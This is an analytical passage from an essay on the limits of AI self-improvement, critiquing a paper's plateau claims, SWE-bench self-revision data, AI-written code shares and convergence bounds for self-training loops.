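Both are elementary facts about sums. The paper interprets them more ambitiously, to mean that an agent's performance levels off if the set of edits it can reach stays fixed, and that the agent can avoid this plateau only if the set keeps growing.

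The dichotomy doesn't establish this. The paper defines quality as a number between 0 and 1, so the gains must shrink however fast the set of possible edits grows, and the second case can never occur. If quality had no maximum, an agent could pass every ceiling without the fixed minimum gain that the paper claims is necessary for escape, because shrinking gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity. The researchers disclose substantial AI assistance in drafting the paper. They used Lean to check the algebra, which caught one false conjecture, but they note that Lean can't check whether the assumptions describe real agents.

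Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that rewriting a scaffold can extend what a frozen model can do, so safety reviews should track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model. This practical hypothesis is still worth testing, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's results fit it. They describe the decisive experiment but did not run it. It would hold the model fixed, add tools one at a time and measure which new tasks become solvable.

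Their own data come from agents that revise code but don't rewrite their scaffolds. Over four rounds on each of 55 SWE-bench tasks, the average gain from each extra round fell from 0.097 to 0.036 and then 0.033 for a weaker model, and from 0.156 to 0.068 and then 0.029 for a stronger one. The loop stopped working on each task once it passed, so later rounds had fewer and harder tasks left to improve. Their first scorer also rejected 23 of 50 patches known to be correct, and a faulty gate like this can easily distort such results.

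They also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company. The amount of code changed fell from one saved version to the next, but it fell similarly in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before such tools existed. The slowdown may therefore be typical of editing in general and provide little evidence about the limits of a frozen model.

### Measures from AI research

Companies already use AI systems to build their successors, but the published measures are indirect. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues report that Anthropic says its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. A share of code does not measure how much faster research progresses. Chen and colleagues note that people still choose which problems to work on. They cite a test with 1,099 research proposals in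 which twelve leading models consistently overrated the proposals' soundness, so a loop that relied on these models to select its research would be biased toward accepting unsound proposals.

### Why a finite run cannot establish a limit

Suppose a self-training loop has run for 1,000 rounds with 10% real data in every batch. Turgeman and Tirer's theorem implies that the fit converges to the truth if the real data continue. If they stop at round 1,001, the sum in the theorem is finite and some error remains forever. The first 1,000 rounds are identical in both cases, so analyzing them alone cannot show which limit the loop will reach.

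Any estimate of the weaker model's future gains depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Its gains so far, 0.097, 0.036 and 0.033, fit a curve that shrinks by 42% each time roughly as well as one that shrinks like 1/*t*. All later gains would total about 0.05 under the first curve, while the next 97 alone would add about 0.33 under the second. Three measurements this noisy can't show whether the loop has almost finished improving or has much further to go.

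More rounds can't remove the problem, but a theorem about the update can. If an update *T* is known to be a contraction with factor γ, then the distance from the current point *x* to the fixed point satisfies

$$\|x-x^*\| \;\le\; \frac{\|T(x)-x\|}{1-\gamma} .$$

If an exact update with γ = 0.9 changes no entry in the Q-table by more than 0.01, every entry is within 0.1 of its limit. This bound depends on γ, which is part of the problem's definition in Q-learning. For a language model that trains on its own answers, or an agent that rewrites its scaffold, no one has shown that the update contracts toward a good fixed point, so a small change in the latest round doesn't bound the distance to one.
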